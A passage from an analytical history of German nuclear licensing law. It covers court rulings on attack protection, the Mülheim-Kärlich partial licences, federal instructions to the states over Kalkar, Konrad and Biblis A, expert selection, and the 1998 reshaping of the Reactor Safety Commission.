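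In April 2008 the Federal Administrative Court held that such attacks are not part of the residual risk that neighbours have to bear, and that the authority must take precautions against them. The case, which concerned the storage hall at Brunsbüttel on the Elbe, returned to the state's higher administrative court, the Schleswig-Holsteinisches Oberverwaltungsgericht (2013). The plaintiff relied on a 2005 study by Gruppe Ökologie, another research group from the critical camp. In June 2013 the court revoked the storage licence because it found that the federal radiation protection office had not properly investigated and assessed the danger from an attack.

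On its face, this was the kind of control the 1985 judgment allows, since a court may find that an authority's investigation was inadequate. Winter had recommended that judges do this more often and send the matter back to the authority instead of settling the science themselves. But the federal environment ministry (Bundesumweltministerium) complained in its *Entwurf eines Siebzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2020) that courts tended to replace the assessments of the authorities and their experts with their own. It explained that the authorities must keep the assumed attacks secret, including the number of attackers and their weapons, so they cannot show a court everything they considered. A judge who sees only part of the file may well conclude that the authority overlooked something.

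The ministry also feared that Germany could not keep its promise to take back its reprocessing waste from abroad if courts kept revoking storage licences. It proposed writing the executive's responsibility into the Act. Under the draft, the authorities decide which attacks a plant must withstand, based on threat assessments by the security agencies. Guidelines then set out the necessary protection. Their benchmark is a dose of 100 millisieverts up to the age of 70, from breathing in radioactive material and from seven days of external radiation. The usual limit for the public from a plant's normal operation is one millisievert a year.

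Under the decisive clause of the amendment, which parliament passed in 2021, protection is sufficient if, in the authority's assessment, the measures in the licence ensure it. The ministry maintained that the amendment merely put established case law into the statute. That is fair as to the rule that judges may not replace the authority's assessment, but a written rule is much easier to defend in court than the ministry's description suggests.

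The ministry had a good argument for secrecy, because publishing the assumed number of attackers would help real attackers decide how many people they needed. But secrecy also shuts out counter-experts, who can criticise a calculation about an airliner only if they know the type of airliner. Parliament could instead have let judges and an outside expert with security clearance read the full file behind closed doors, and let the judges base their ruling on it. The new section applies only to sabotage and attacks, so if neighbours challenge a licence over the risk of an ordinary accident, such as a fire or a dropped fuel cask, the authority still has to show that it considered the experts who disagreed.

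## Mülheim-Kärlich and licensing in stages

In January 1975, the month Wyhl received its first licence, neighbouring Rhineland-Palatinate granted one for a reactor at Mülheim-Kärlich, on the Rhine near Koblenz. The operator, RWE, built the reactor and then lost the licence, whereas at Wyhl the operator kept its licence but never built the reactor.

### How partial licences work

A large reactor took many years to design and build, and many of the detailed drawings did not exist at the start, so the authorities approved it in stages. An early partial licence might cover the site, the overall concept and the foundations. Later ones might cover the cooling systems, the fuel and finally operation.

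If each licence covered only its own stage, a ministry could approve the foundations of a reactor that it would later have to refuse. To prevent this, section 18 of the *Atomrechtliche Verfahrensverordnung* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1977), the ordinance on nuclear licensing procedure, allows a partial licence only if a provisional examination shows that the whole plant will meet the conditions for construction and operation. The applicant must also have a legitimate interest in proceeding by stages, and must submit final details for the stage in question and enough about the rest of the plant for a provisional assessment.

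Lawyers call the result the provisional positive overall judgement. It binds the ministry unless a later, more detailed examination finds a problem or scientific knowledge advances. At the first stage, a TÜV must check the foundations in full and also forecast whether an emergency cooling system that exists only in outline will be good enough.

The operator gets an early start and some assurance that the ministry will not change its mind without a reason. The ministry can examine the cooling system once proper drawings exist. Staged licensing is also used in ordinary pollution control. LAI's *Vollzugshinweise „Verfahrensbeschleunigung durch Teilgenehmigung und vorzeitigen Beginn“*, official guidance from a joint working group of the federation and the states, recommends it to save time. Applicants there must update the earlier documents with each new application, so that by the last stage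 the documents form a full application for the whole plant.

Staged licensing lets neighbours go to court before much has been built, which is an advantage. But there is normally only one period for objections, and it covers the whole plant. Under section 4 of the ordinance, later stages need a new public notice only if the project has changed in certain important ways. People may therefore have to object to the emergency cooling before the operator has finished designing it. Once a partial licence is final, section 7b of the Atomic Energy Act also stops them from challenging later stages with facts they could have raised against the earlier one.

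Meanwhile the operator keeps spending. Suppose a plant costs DM 7 billion in seven equal stages, and just before the last stage the ministry learns something that would have made it refuse the first licence. If the ministry had refused at the outset, the operator would have lost its planning work. Now the operator would lose the DM 6 billion it has spent, and it would probably sue the state. The legal safety standard is the same in both cases, but most ministers would find the later refusal harder. The TÜV would also be in an awkward position, because its forecast would have helped bring about that spending.

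This matters most for questions about the site, because an operator can replace a pump in the sixth stage but can't move the reactor. The earthquake risk should therefore be settled before anyone pours concrete. At Mülheim-Kärlich, the courts were still considering it 23 years after the first licence.

### A reactor 70 metres from its approved position

Rhineland-Palatinate had no fossil fuels and wanted to produce more of its own energy. According to KuLaDig's *Kernkraftwerk Mülheim-Kärlich* (2015), an entry in a regional heritage database, the planners rejected one alternative site for lack of space and another because of floods. They chose Mülheim-Kärlich although it lay in the Neuwied Basin, an area known for earthquakes. RWE applied for a licence on 22 December 1972 and ordered the complete plant in January 1973, two years before it had permission to build anything.

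The state granted the first partial licence on 9 January 1975. Construction began a week later, according to *Mülheim-Kärlich nuclear power plant*, a page on the federal and state nuclear safety portal. But the builders put the reactor in a different place from the one in the licence. A geological fault ran under the planned position, so RWE moved the reactor building and the turbine hall by about 70 metres, according to RWE Power's *Anlage Mülheim-Kärlich*. KuLaDig gives the distance as 76 metres and adds that the builders also rearranged the buildings, leaving a gap 14 metres wide.

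Moving the reactor off the fault was sensible because ground movement along it could have torn the foundations apart. But the move did almost nothing to reduce shaking. If an earthquake starts 10 kilometres below the plant, moving the reactor 70 metres sideways increases its distance from the source by about 25 centimetres. Separated buildings can also sway differently in an earthquake, and any pipe between them has to withstand the difference. So even a change that made the plant safer overall needed a new assessment.

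According to KuLaDig, the ministry took only cursory note of the change. It let construction go ahead through a release, a decision that work may start, without first licensing the new layout. Helga Vowinckel, a Koblenz schoolteacher who had co-founded a local group against the plant in 1972, went to court. On 4 February 1977 the Koblenz administrative court granted her urgent application. It found the release unlawful because the plans had changed in ways important to safety, and RWE had to stop building until it had the missing approvals. Opponents named the 14-metre gap after her.

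The licensing ordinance dates from 18 February 1977, two weeks after that order. In its later wording, it requires a new public notice for a changed building layout if the change could significantly increase the loads on parts of the plant in an accident the plant has to withstand. The ministry may waive the notice if the safety drawbacks are small compared with the gains. RWE could have argued plausibly that moving away from a geological fault met this test. That argument would have been harder to make for the rearranged buildings, at least until someone had calculated the new loads.

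### The Constitutional Court on procedure

The dispute reached the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled in December 1979. As in the Kalkar case, the judges held that the Basic Law permits the peaceful use of nuclear energy. They also reasoned that the state has a duty to protect life and health, and that because it allows private companies to run dangerous plants, it fulfils much of this duty through the licensing procedure. An authority can therefore violate neighbours' basic rights by ignoring procedural rules that exist to protect them.

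The complaint failed. Two of the judges dissented from the result because they thought the authority had bypassed the public in just this way when it handled the changed design.

The principle was still valuable to people living near a reactor. A resident without engineering training can't check a calculation of how a containment behaves in an earthquake, but can check whether the ministry published the new layout, whether there was a chance to object and whether the licence describes the actual building. If these procedural rules protect a basic right, a court has to take a breach seriously even when every engineer involved believes the plant is safe.

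RWE and the state had fair warning from the ruling. In 1979 the plant was years from completion, and the ministry could have started a new procedure for the first licence, with correct drawings and a new period for objections. Instead, the state approved the move in the second partial licence. According to RWE Power, nobody corrected the first licence.

### Thirteen months of operation

The reactor produced its first chain reaction on 1 March 1986, eight weeks before the Chernobyl accident. It reached full power that September, but in October the state's higher administrative court stopped it because the cooling tower lacked a permit under pollution law.

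There were also doubts about the design, though it was not the reason the plant closed. The reactor system came from the American firm Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor at Three Mile Island. In early 1987, Social Democratic members of parliament questioned the government about the design. They included Volker Hauff, who had presented the first German Risk Study as research minister. *Sicherheit des Atomkraftwerks Mülheim-Kärlich* (Deutscher Bundestag, 1987) contains the government's answers.

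Commercial operation began in August 1987. On 9 September 1988 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the first partial licence, and RWE disconnected the plant the same day. RWE counts 405 days of commercial operation. KuLaDig gives 100 days, presumably excluding trial operation, since the 10,291 gigawatt-hours it reports would have taken about 350 days at full power.

The first licence contained the basic approval of the site and the concept, and the later licences built on it. But it approved a plant in a different place with a different layout. The second licence covered the buildings as built but did not replace the overall judgement in the first, so no licence contained a valid overall judgement on the plant that was running. RWE Power attributes the annulment to the missing correction of the site and calls this a procedural error, which understates the mistake.

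KuLaDig reports that the state government, which Helmut Kohl had led until 1976, also drew sharp criticism for setting too few conditions and tolerating breaches of the Act. It quotes a verdict that the licensing procedure was an object lesson in making things run smoothly for the authority while overriding the rights of the citizens affected.

### What the experts had assessed

TÜV Rheinland, the state's authorised expert, very probably noticed that the reactor building was 70 metres from its licensed position. Hüser (1990), a Green member of the Bundestag, pointed out in *AKW Mülheim-Kärlich* that the Reactor Safety Commission had also discussed the plant several times before the first licence. Hüser asked the federal government what conditions the commission had wanted RWE to meet before that licence, and when and how RWE had met them, and requested references to the documents.

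These were good questions, because an expert opinion can be right in every detail and still not support a licence for a different plant. The engineers assess particular drawings for a particular site, in answer to a question from the ministry. Nothing in the reasons reported for the 1988 judgment suggests that TÜV Rheinland miscalculated, but good work on its part couldn't save a licence that described a different plant.

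The ministry was responsible for noticing this, but an expert could have made the mistake harder to miss. Each expert opinion could have begun by listing everything that had changed since the first licence and stating plainly whether the forecast for the whole plant still held. For Mülheim-Kärlich, the first item on the list after 1975 would have been the reactor's new position. A minister who received such a list would have had trouble explaining later why the state had not amended the licence.

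### The second licence and the earthquake question

RWE applied for a new first partial licence in 1989, and the state granted it in 1990. The licence did not take immediate effect, so the reactor stayed off while neighbours challenged the licence. RWE kept the plant ready to start during the challenge.

A replacement licence had one large disadvantage for RWE, because courts judge a licence by the state of knowledge on the day it was granted. The 1990 decision therefore had to deal with fifteen more years of seismology than the earlier decision for the same site.

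A seismologist first works out the strongest earthquake a plant has to withstand, mainly from historical records and the region's geology, and then estimates how violently the ground would move. Structural engineers use that estimate to calculate the loads on walls, pipes and pumps, and the TÜV checks their results. If the seismologist assumes a peak acceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared and the right figure is 2, the actual loads would be roughly a third higher than calculated. Even if the TÜV recalculated every pipe correctly, it would be checking the plant against the wrong earthquake. The ministry therefore has to ask whether the seismologist's assumptions are sound, which can't be judged from the structural calculations.

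On 21 November 1995 the higher administrative court in Koblenz annulled the new licence as well, after reviewing how the authority had assessed the earthquake risk. The Federal Administrative Court upheld the annulment on 14 January 1998. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International attributed the decision to a failure to resolve the earthquake issues adequately. *Mülheim-Kärlich, zweite Runde* (1998), an article in the left-wing weekly Jungle World, likewise reported that nobody had sufficiently examined the plant's earthquake safety. According to KuLaDig, the court believed that what was known about the earthquake hazard required a completely new licensing procedure.

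All three accounts describe a fault in the authority's investigation. None reports a finding that the reactor would have failed in an earthquake, or that a particular seismologist was wrong. This fits the limits that the 1985 Wyhl judgment had set for the courts. A court dealing with the Biblis reactors later noted that the 1998 judgment had expressly recognised the authority's freedom to assess risks. But Rülle-Hengesbach, the plaintiffs' lawyer, argued that the judges in 1998 had examined the substance of the earthquake assessment and that the authority's freedom had not saved the licence.

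She was arguing for her clients, but she had a point. In practice it is hard to decide whether an authority has investigated enough without some view of the science. A judge has to know why the strength of a past earthquake near Koblenz matters before sending the ministry back to check whether it might have been underestimated. But the two readings are compatible. The ministry may choose between seismologists who disagree, as long as it finds out what they disagree about and gives a reason for its choice.

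The courts did not establish whether the plant was safe, and the reported reason for the final judgment was that the earthquake issues remained open. RWE Power therefore claims too much when it maintains that the long legal fight showed there were no technical or safety defects behind the shutdown. Germany's radiation protection office put all the plant's reportable events at the lowest level of the international scale, but this is little evidence of earthquake safety, because a reactor can run for decades without experiencing the earthquake that its designers have to plan for.

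### The cost of the plant and the settlement of 2000

The plant cost about DM 7 billion to build and generated 11.3 billion kilowatt-hours in its lifetime, so construction alone cost about 62 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour. After the 1998 judgment, RWE put its total loss, including maintenance, replacement electricity and dismantling, at about DM 11.5 billion, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

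RWE also claimed damages from the state and put the cost of keeping the idle plant ready at about DM 1 million a day. If amending the first licence, with a new public notice and hearing, had delayed construction for a year at that rate, it would have cost roughly DM 365 million, or about 3% of the eventual loss. Skipping the amendment therefore made financial sense only if the chance of losing the licence was below about 3%. A delay in 1975 would have cost less than this, because there was little to maintain.

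By March 1998 RWE had started a new licensing procedure, in which the authority would have had to examine the entire plant and its site against the current state of science and technology. A reactor ordered in 1973 would have found this hard to pass, and Jungle World wrote that it was more than doubtful the plant would ever run again.

In June 2000 the federal government and the electricity companies agreed to phase out nuclear power by giving each reactor a fixed amount of electricity it could still produce. RWE gave up Mülheim-Kärlich and dropped its claim for damages against the state. In return it received an allowance to produce 107 billion kilowatt-hours at other nuclear plants. That was about ten years of Mülheim-Kärlich's output, and more than nine times what the plant had ever generated.

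The deal was good for RWE, considering that the company had no valid licence and no certainty of getting one, and for Rhineland-Palatinate, which escaped the lawsuit. But the allowance had value only while RWE had other reactors in which to use it, and in 2011 parliament set fixed closing dates for all of them. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2016), the Federal Constitutional Court, held that such allowances share in the constitutional protection of the plants, although they are not property in their own right. In 2021 the federal government agreed to pay RWE €880 million, most of it for the part of the Mülheim-Kärlich allowance that the company could no longer use.

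RWE removed the last fuel in 2002 and started dismantling the plant in 2004, which required another licence. Its application for that licence, the *Antrag auf Erteilung einer Stilllegungs- und 1. Abbaugenehmigung für das Kernkraftwerk Mülheim-Kärlich* (2002), had to list the partial licences under which RWE had built and run the plant, and the list begins with the second partial licence.

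## State governments opposed to nuclear power, and federal instructions

At Mülheim-Kärlich, the state government wanted a reactor and was careless about the procedure. From the mid-1980s, other state governments wanted to stop reactors, and their ministries still chose the experts. The Social Democrats (SPD) supported nuclear power while they governed in Bonn but turned against it after losing power there in 1982. In August 1986 their party conference voted to give it up within ten years. They could not change the Atomic Energy Act while in opposition in Bonn, but they had to carry it out in the states they governed. BMUV (2007) describes repeated disputes between these states and the federal government. It took three Constitutional Court judgments, on Kalkar, Konrad and Biblis A, to settle how far federal instructions could go.

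A state minister could not easily refuse a licence just because his party disliked nuclear power. In October 1985 the jurist Steinberg told a committee of North Rhine-Westphalia's parliament that the state had very little freedom to refuse further licences for the Kalkar breeder. The state was bound by the 17 partial licences it had already granted, and the federal government could issue it instructions. A minister who wanted to stop the plant therefore needed a technical reason from an expert.

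### New experts for the Kalkar breeder

The most detailed account of what followed is *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte* (Marth 1992). Marth wrote this history of the project at the Karlsruhe research centre that had developed the breeder, and dedicated it to his colleagues there. He is reliable on dates and documents but less so on his opponents' motives.

Economics minister Reimut Jochimsen took over the licensing of the breeder after the SPD won the state election of May 1985. That October his ministry granted another partial licence, which included the provisional positive overall judgement on the plant. Nine months later, before telling the operator, he announced at a press conference that the ministry could no longer give this judgement. He argued that the plant resembled the Chernobyl reactor, that the old calculations of the breeder's worst-case accident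 were unreliable, and that faults during testing cast doubt on the plant's quality.

The Chernobyl accident had happened in between, so a change of mind was not suspicious in itself. But an SPD energy council chaired by Jochimsen had resolved on 28 April 1986, before it knew of the accident, that the law should ban the use of plutonium. Such a ban would have stopped the breeder even if the operator had solved every technical problem. Jochimsen, the minister who had to judge the application, had already committed himself to an answer, much like the ministers at Wyhl who sat on the electricity company's supervisory board. The federal government was hardly neutral either, because its research ministry was paying nearly half of the plant's DM 6.5 billion construction cost.

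The ministry kept TÜV Rheinland as its main expert but replaced GRS on one important question, the Bethe-Tait accident, in which a burst of energy is released inside the reactor vessel. GRS had assessed this accident for years and reached a clearly favourable conclusion in autumn 1986. The ministry, whose state was a part-owner of GRS, then gave the rest of the work to Elektrowatt, a Swiss engineering company. Marth complains that Elektrowatt had hardly any experience of the subject and needed almost a year to learn it. The ministry also hired specialists from an anti-nuclear group around the University of Bremen, and some of its new experts had advised plaintiffs in earlier lawsuits.

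The experts disagreed about the size of the energy burst. In 1984 two critics, Donderer and Tränkle, used the American computer code SIMMER to calculate a much larger release than the ministry had used as the basis for an earlier licence. Analysts at Karlsruhe replied that modelling errors had made the calculation numerically unstable. The Reactor Safety Commission (RSK) held a special meeting on the accident in autumn 1987, with specialists from France, Britain, Japan and the United States. Its experts concluded that the release would stay far below the 370 megajoules the plant was designed to withstand, about the energy of 90 kilograms of TNT. The participants also thought that SIMMER was not yet good enough to use in licensing.

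The critics had the weaker case. They never published their calculations or submitted them to a conference, so other specialists had little chance to check them. However, Karlsruhe was defending its own reactor, and the four foreign countries all had breeder programmes. If the verdict on SIMMER was right and nobody could trust a code written for the later stages of such an accident, the critics' high figure lost its support, but there was also less reason to be confident that the true figure was low.

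Jochimsen's ministry never settled the disagreement. It could have made both teams run their codes on the same data until they found the assumption on which they differed. Instead, Jochimsen announced in spring 1987 that he intended to refuse the next partial licence, which covered delivery and storage of the fuel. The operator withdrew the fuel from that application, leaving construction work amounting to 1–2% of the plant. The ministry had still not decided on the remaining work when the project ended in 1991, almost eight years after the original application.

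TÜV Rheinland openly contradicted the minister. In August 1986 the leader of the Christian Democratic opposition asked for its view, and its head, Kuhlmann, replied in a six-page personal letter. He called the comparison with Chernobyl superficial and saw no safety reason to keep the breeder from starting. He thought only "a political decision" remained. Telling the opposition this was risky for a TÜV while the minister was choosing experts. But Kuhlmann was also defending years of his own company's work, and a finding that the breeder was unsafe would have embarrassed TÜV Rheinland as well as the operator.

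### The instruction of April 1988

On 27 April 1988 federal environment minister Klaus Töpfer issued a binding instruction to Jochimsen's ministry under Article 85 of the Basic Law.

The state had to base the rest of the procedure on Töpfer's legal views about the provisional positive overall judgement, the operator's legitimate interest in proceeding by stages, and the extent to which earlier licences bound the state and protected the plant. Töpfer also adopted the RSK's assessment of what Chernobyl meant for Kalkar. In April 1987 the RSK had found important differences between the two reactors in almost every part of the design, and had ruled out an accident at Kalkar that would destroy all the barriers, as at Chernobyl. He told the state "therefore" to refrain from commissioning further expert opinions. He did not order it to grant a licence, and he promised a separate statement on the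 energy burst.

The state had wanted a second opinion on Chernobyl. It sued one day before the deadline, arguing among other things that the instruction was too vague and wrongly favoured the RSK. At the hearing in February 1990, the judges were most interested in the ban on the second opinion. The state called it a ban on thinking, while the federal government said it was avoiding duplicate work.

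Töpfer had a good technical argument, since the two reactors worked on different principles. He also had reason to suspect that the state wanted delay more than information. Keeping the idle plant ready cost DM 105 million a year from 1988, so waiting six months for an expert opinion would have cost more than DM 50 million. The operator also had to reimburse the expert's bill, so a hostile ministry could prolong the procedure cheaply. The operator could have challenged the bill for an unnecessary opinion or sued the ministry for failing to decide, but the project's managers expected either case to take two or three years.

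Still, a complete ban on the second opinion was a bad answer to the problem, because it let a federal minister choose the advice he agreed with and stop the state from testing it. He could have allowed the second opinion and set a deadline for it.

### The judgment of May 1990

On 22 May 1990 the Constitutional Court rejected the state's case on every point. The judges divided the execution of the Act into two powers. The state always keeps the power to act towards outsiders, for example by granting a licence or ordering an operator to close a plant. It also decides on the substance, such as whether a containment is strong enough, but the federal government may claim that power at any time.

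The federal government must normally give the state a chance to comment before it issues an instruction, and the instruction must be clear. The state must then obey, even if it thinks the instruction is unwise or unlawful. The only exception is an order to do something utterly irresponsible. The federal government is responsible for the content, but the state still issues the decision and has to answer for it to the people affected, such as the reactor's neighbours. A state minister could therefore have to license a reactor he thought was dangerous.

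The federal minister could therefore decide against an expert opinion that the state had commissioned, paid for and agreed with. Töpfer didn't need a majority of the experts to support him, and he could stop the state from consulting some of them.

Yet ten months after this victory, the federal research minister and the companies paying for the breeder abandoned it. The federal government could decide what the state had to conclude, but it relied on the state ministry to commission expert opinions, examine them and draft the licence. According to Marth, officials often took months to appoint an expert, then months or even years to review the finished opinion, and kept adding questions. The weekly newspaper Die Zeit called this "kalkarisieren". Horst Sendler, a former president of the Federal Administrative Court, compared it to a work-to-rule by employers instead of workers.

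Marth thought it pointless to speculate about whether the officials were following political orders or were unwilling or unable to do the work. He also blamed Töpfer's ministry for never setting up its own technical group to follow the procedure. By late 1990 the governing parties in Bonn also needed money for German reunification, and their members were no longer certain to vote for more spending on Kalkar. The research ministry and the companies blamed the project's end entirely on North Rhine-Westphalia, which was convenient for them.

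### The Konrad repository

At Konrad, a former iron ore mine at Salzgitter in Lower Saxony, the federal government was also the applicant. It wanted to use the mine as a repository for radioactive waste that gives off little heat. The federal radiation protection office (BfS) submitted the plans, Lower Saxony's environment ministry had to decide on them, and Töpfer could give orders to both.

The procedure had been running since August 1982. On 15 June 1990 the state ministry wrote that the documents were complete and ready for public inspection. Schmidt-Eriksen points out in *Planfeststellungsverfahren Schacht Konrad* that a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office six days later. The new environment minister, Monika Griefahn, wanted the BfS to supply an environmental impact study first. Töpfer relied on the letter of 15 June and considered the existing documents sufficient.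 On 24 January 1991 he instructed Griefahn to begin public participation.

A letter from the last week of an outgoing government is poor evidence that the documents were complete. Only one sentence in the plans covered the rock that miners would bring to the surface. The rock would go to an old open pit nearby unless somebody found another use for it. An environmental study would have had to cover what might wash out of such a heap. But opening the documents to the public did not commit anyone to granting a licence, and people could have asked about the heap in their objections.

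In April 1991 the Constitutional Court again sided with the federal government. It held that checking a repository's environmental effects is part of carrying out the Atomic Energy Act, so the federal government may issue instructions about that too. The judges found that it could do so even though the applicant was a federal office.

Schmidt-Eriksen pointed out that the federal minister could therefore tell the BfS how to write its application and then tell Lower Saxony how to decide on it. The approval of a repository also replaces permits under other laws, and the jurist Ossenbühl argued that federal instructions extended to those as well. Schmidt-Eriksen objected that the minister could then manage Lower Saxony's waters from Bonn.

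The judges were right that the federation had a legal duty to dispose of the waste, and one state should not be able to block this with endless requests for documents. But when the same minister directs both the applicant and the authority, an expert appointed by the state may be the only person in the procedure with no reason to please him. The state should at least have kept an unconditional right to commission and publish one opinion of its own, even if the minister then overruled it. Lower Saxony approved the repository in May 2002, almost twenty years after the application.

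### Biblis A under changing governments

In the mid-1980s Hesse had also tried to slow the breeder at Kalkar by stopping a factory in Hanau from making its fuel, but the federal government soon ordered the state to let the work continue. Hesse's longest dispute with the federal government was over Biblis A, an older reactor next to the one in GRS's risk study.

After an incident at the Biblis A reactor in 1987, a safety assessment found that it needed additional equipment. In 1991 the state of Hesse ordered the operator, RWE, to make 49 improvements. RWE applied for licences for some of these, and the ministry granted eight that year. A change of state government then ended the cooperation. *The Kernkraftwerk Biblis-A Decision of the Federal Constitutional Court* (Gille 2002) shows how closely the next steps followed the elections.

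| Period | Federal government | Government of Hesse | Decisions on Biblis A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1991 | Christian Democrats and Free Democrats | Christian Democrats and Free Democrats | Hesse orders 49 improvements |
| 1991 to 1998 | Christian Democrats and Free Democrats | SPD and Greens | Hesse refuses further licences and drafts closure orders from 1994 to 1997; federal instructions block each one |
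| Late 1998 to early 1999 | SPD and Greens | SPD and Greens | The federal ministry withdraws these instructions in March 1999 |
| From April 1999 | SPD and Greens | Christian Democrats and Free Democrats | Hesse licenses several improvements and continued operation; the federal ministry forbids further licences without its consent |

In the mid-1990s Hesse's ministry wanted to close the reactor because it still had deficiencies, but refused to license further improvements. It may have had good reasons to refuse, since any improvement must meet the current state of science and technology, and RWE's proposals may have fallen short. But as a result, people nearby lived with a reactor that kept running without all the equipment the state had considered necessary in 1991.

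Both camps could accept the list of 49 improvements and still disagree about whether the reactor should be allowed to run until they were made. If the missing equipment added ten core melts per million years of operation, running for another three years without it would add a 3 in 100,000 chance of a core melt. An expert can estimate that risk, but the ministry decides whether it is acceptable. The elections probably changed that decision more than they changed anyone's view of the equipment.

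The federal government then bypassed Hesse and dealt directly with RWE. In an annex to the phase-out agreement of June 2000, it promised to check which measures Biblis A still needed and to tell Hesse to speed up the licences. Federal officials negotiated the details with the company. That summer the federal ministry sent RWE a statement on the remaining deficiencies, with a copy to Hesse and a letter asking for an action plan.

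Hesse argued before the Constitutional Court that only a state may deal with an operator about a particular plant, even informally. The federal government answered that it had merely made political commitments in preparation for a new law. It added that Hesse could have followed the phase-out talks in the newspapers.

The court ruled for the federal government on 19 February 2002. Once the federal government has shown that it intends to decide on the substance, it may talk to the operator directly and reach informal agreements, but it may not issue binding decisions or take over the state's administration. It does not have to involve the state while it is only gathering information. The judges did not define when informal talks would amount to a takeover.

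Two judges, Di Fabio and Mellinghoff, dissented, arguing that the federal government may direct a state only through the state's own government, because otherwise nobody can tell who is responsible. The majority had a point, since it is hard to decide on a reactor's safety without asking the operator questions, but the dissenters understood better what happens after such talks. If the federal ministry has already gone through the deficiencies with RWE, an expert hired by Hesse who finds another one seems to be reopening a settled deal, and the state's formal power to issue the licence is worth much less.

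### Opinion shopping and the credibility of the TÜVs

Kalkar is good evidence that ministers looked for experts who would agree with them. Suppose a reactor is safe enough to license, but each expert has a 20% chance of wrongly finding a fatal flaw. A ministry that consults one expert will be misled one time in five. If it can keep asking until somebody objects, and the experts' mistakes are independent, at least one of five experts will object about two times in three. A ministry that wants to approve a dangerous plant can likewise keep asking until an expert calls it safe.

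A change of expert does not prove this, since a new expert might find mistakes that a long-serving one has missed. Elektrowatt was also an engineering company, not a campaign group, so Jochimsen could not have been sure of getting the answer he wanted. The timing counts against him, because GRS lost the work after it had reached a favourable conclusion. The same decision would have been much easier to defend if he had appointed a second expert before GRS reported and promised to publish both results.

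Supporters of nuclear power were no more neutral in choosing their experts. Before Jochimsen took over, the state ministry then responsible had asked Karlsruhe, which had developed the breeder, to check the physics of the core. Karlsruhe found nothing wrong with the manufacturer's methods or results. Töpfer adopted the RSK's opinion and forbade the state to commission another opinion.

Defenders of the TÜVs can point out that governments with opposite aims used the same companies. TÜV Rheinland worked on the breeder for ministers who wanted it to run and for one who did not, and its judgement remained favourable after the change of minister. This is some evidence that the company was independent of the ministry. It is weaker evidence that both sides trusted it, because a TÜV with a regional monopoly was hard to replace, and Jochimsen could keep TÜV Rheinland without following its advice.

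The episode also does not show that a TÜV was independent of the operators, because Kuhlmann's letter contained exactly the conclusion the operator wanted. The better test is a case in which a government wants a plant to run and receives an unwelcome finding. The safety assessment of Biblis A comes close, because it led a pro-nuclear government in Hesse to order 49 improvements. But the government could accept that finding fairly easily, because RWE had to pay and the reactor could keep running.

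## The Reactor Safety Commission and its new membership in 1999

When Klaus Töpfer, the federal environment minister, issued his instruction on the Kalkar breeder in 1988, he relied on the Reactor Safety Commission (RSK) for his view of what Chernobyl meant for the plant. Ten years later Jürgen Trittin, a Green who then held the same office, dissolved the commission because he thought it too friendly to nuclear power.

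### What the commission does

The federal minister for atomic energy set up the Reactor Safety Commission (RSK) in 1958, a year before the Atomic Energy Act. *Empfehlungen der Reaktor-Sicherheitskommission (RSK) 1975-1977* (Schneider, 1978) describes its members as independent experts from various fields who met in confidence and made recommendations to the minister. From 1971 the government published these recommendations in its official gazette. Today the RSK has four committees, on plant systems, pressurised components, electrical equipment and reactor operation, according to *Advisory committees*, a page on the federal and state nuclear safety portal.

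An RSK recommendation is not binding until an authority turns it into a licence condition or an order, or the federal minister turns it into an instruction. But few officials wanted to have to justify in court why they had ignored the RSK. Lindner (1999), in the Jungle World article *Trittin legt schon mal vor*, called the recommendations almost binding and thought they had great influence on lawsuits and licensing.

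The TÜVs' Institute for Reactor Safety had published the commission's earlier recommendations, and the institute's successor, GRS, took over the commission's secretariat in 1977. The secretariat's work included summarising the state of knowledge and analysing technical questions. GRS also did much of the preparatory work for the commission's 1981 guidelines for pressurised water reactors, which set the basic safety requirements for the Konvoi plants. The commission's members had other jobs, so whoever wrote the background papers had considerable influence over what they discussed.

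### The old commission

Between September 1975 and December 1977 the RSK met 24 times. It advised, for example, on whether Biblis B could start up and on part of the cooling system at Kalkar.

The commission could do careful work, as it did in September 1975 when it assessed the American Rasmussen report and identified human error and common-cause failures as problems. Both later caused difficulties in the German Risk Study. The commission also recommended more German research on risk. But in the same statement it gave the opinion that stricter safety requirements at least made up for the larger population near German plants, before anyone had done the German study that could have tested this.

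In March 1977, within days of the Freiburg judgment on Wyhl, the RSK adopted a statement about the ruling, and the interior minister gave the statement to the press. The minister's advisers were entitled to comment on a judgment about pressure vessels, but opponents of the reactor would have found it hard to see them as neutral afterwards.

Lindner complained that only defenders of nuclear power had sat on the RSK and the radiation protection commission. The complaint had some basis, since Werner Hartel, a member of the old RSK, worked for the Hamburg electricity company HEW. A power company engineer knows things about running a reactor that a professor may not, so giving one a seat is reasonable, but it is harder to defend having no well-informed opponent of nuclear power there to question him.

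### Trittin's appointments

Trittin dissolved both commissions in mid-December 1998 without clearing it with Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's office. Schröder had just held preliminary talks with the electricity industry about the phase-out without including Trittin. The timing suggests that Trittin was partly asserting himself against the chancellor.

Schröder, the electricity companies and the opposition were furious, according to Lindner. The economics minister, Werner Müller, wanted to leave the new appointments to the phase-out talks with the industry. That would have been worse than what Trittin did, because the companies could have bargained over who would judge the safety of their reactors.

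Wilhelm Simson, the head of the energy group Viag, was more accommodating. He proposed giving opponents of nuclear power, supporters and independent experts a third of the seats each. Trittin appointed 14 people to the RSK, so Simson's formula would have given the opponents four or five seats. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Trittin counted three opponents, three supporters and eight neutral members.

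The critics were Lothar Hahn, who became chairman, a colleague of his from the Öko-Institut, and Richard Donderer of Physikerbüro Bremen, whose calculations for the Kalkar breeder the old RSK had rejected. The supporters were Hartel, a manager from a nuclear services company in Essen, and Wolfgang Thomas of GRS. Thomas counted as overtly pro-nuclear although he came from the federal government's own expert organisation. He and Hartel were the only members of the old RSK to keep their seats.

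The eight neutral members could outvote the rest if they agreed, so the commission's balance depended mainly on them. Trittin's count is therefore only as reliable as his judgement of who was neutral, and he had a strong interest in how members were classified. Still, the three critics could make the other eleven deal with an objection, even if they could not win a vote.

### The new statutes and the objections to them

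Trittin also replaced the joint statute of January 1990 with a separate one for each commission, dated 22 December 1998. The Free Democrats, by then in opposition, questioned the government about the changes (Deutscher Bundestag, *Satzungsänderung bei der Strahlenschutzkommission und bei der Reaktorsicherheitskommission und Neubesetzungen*, 1999).

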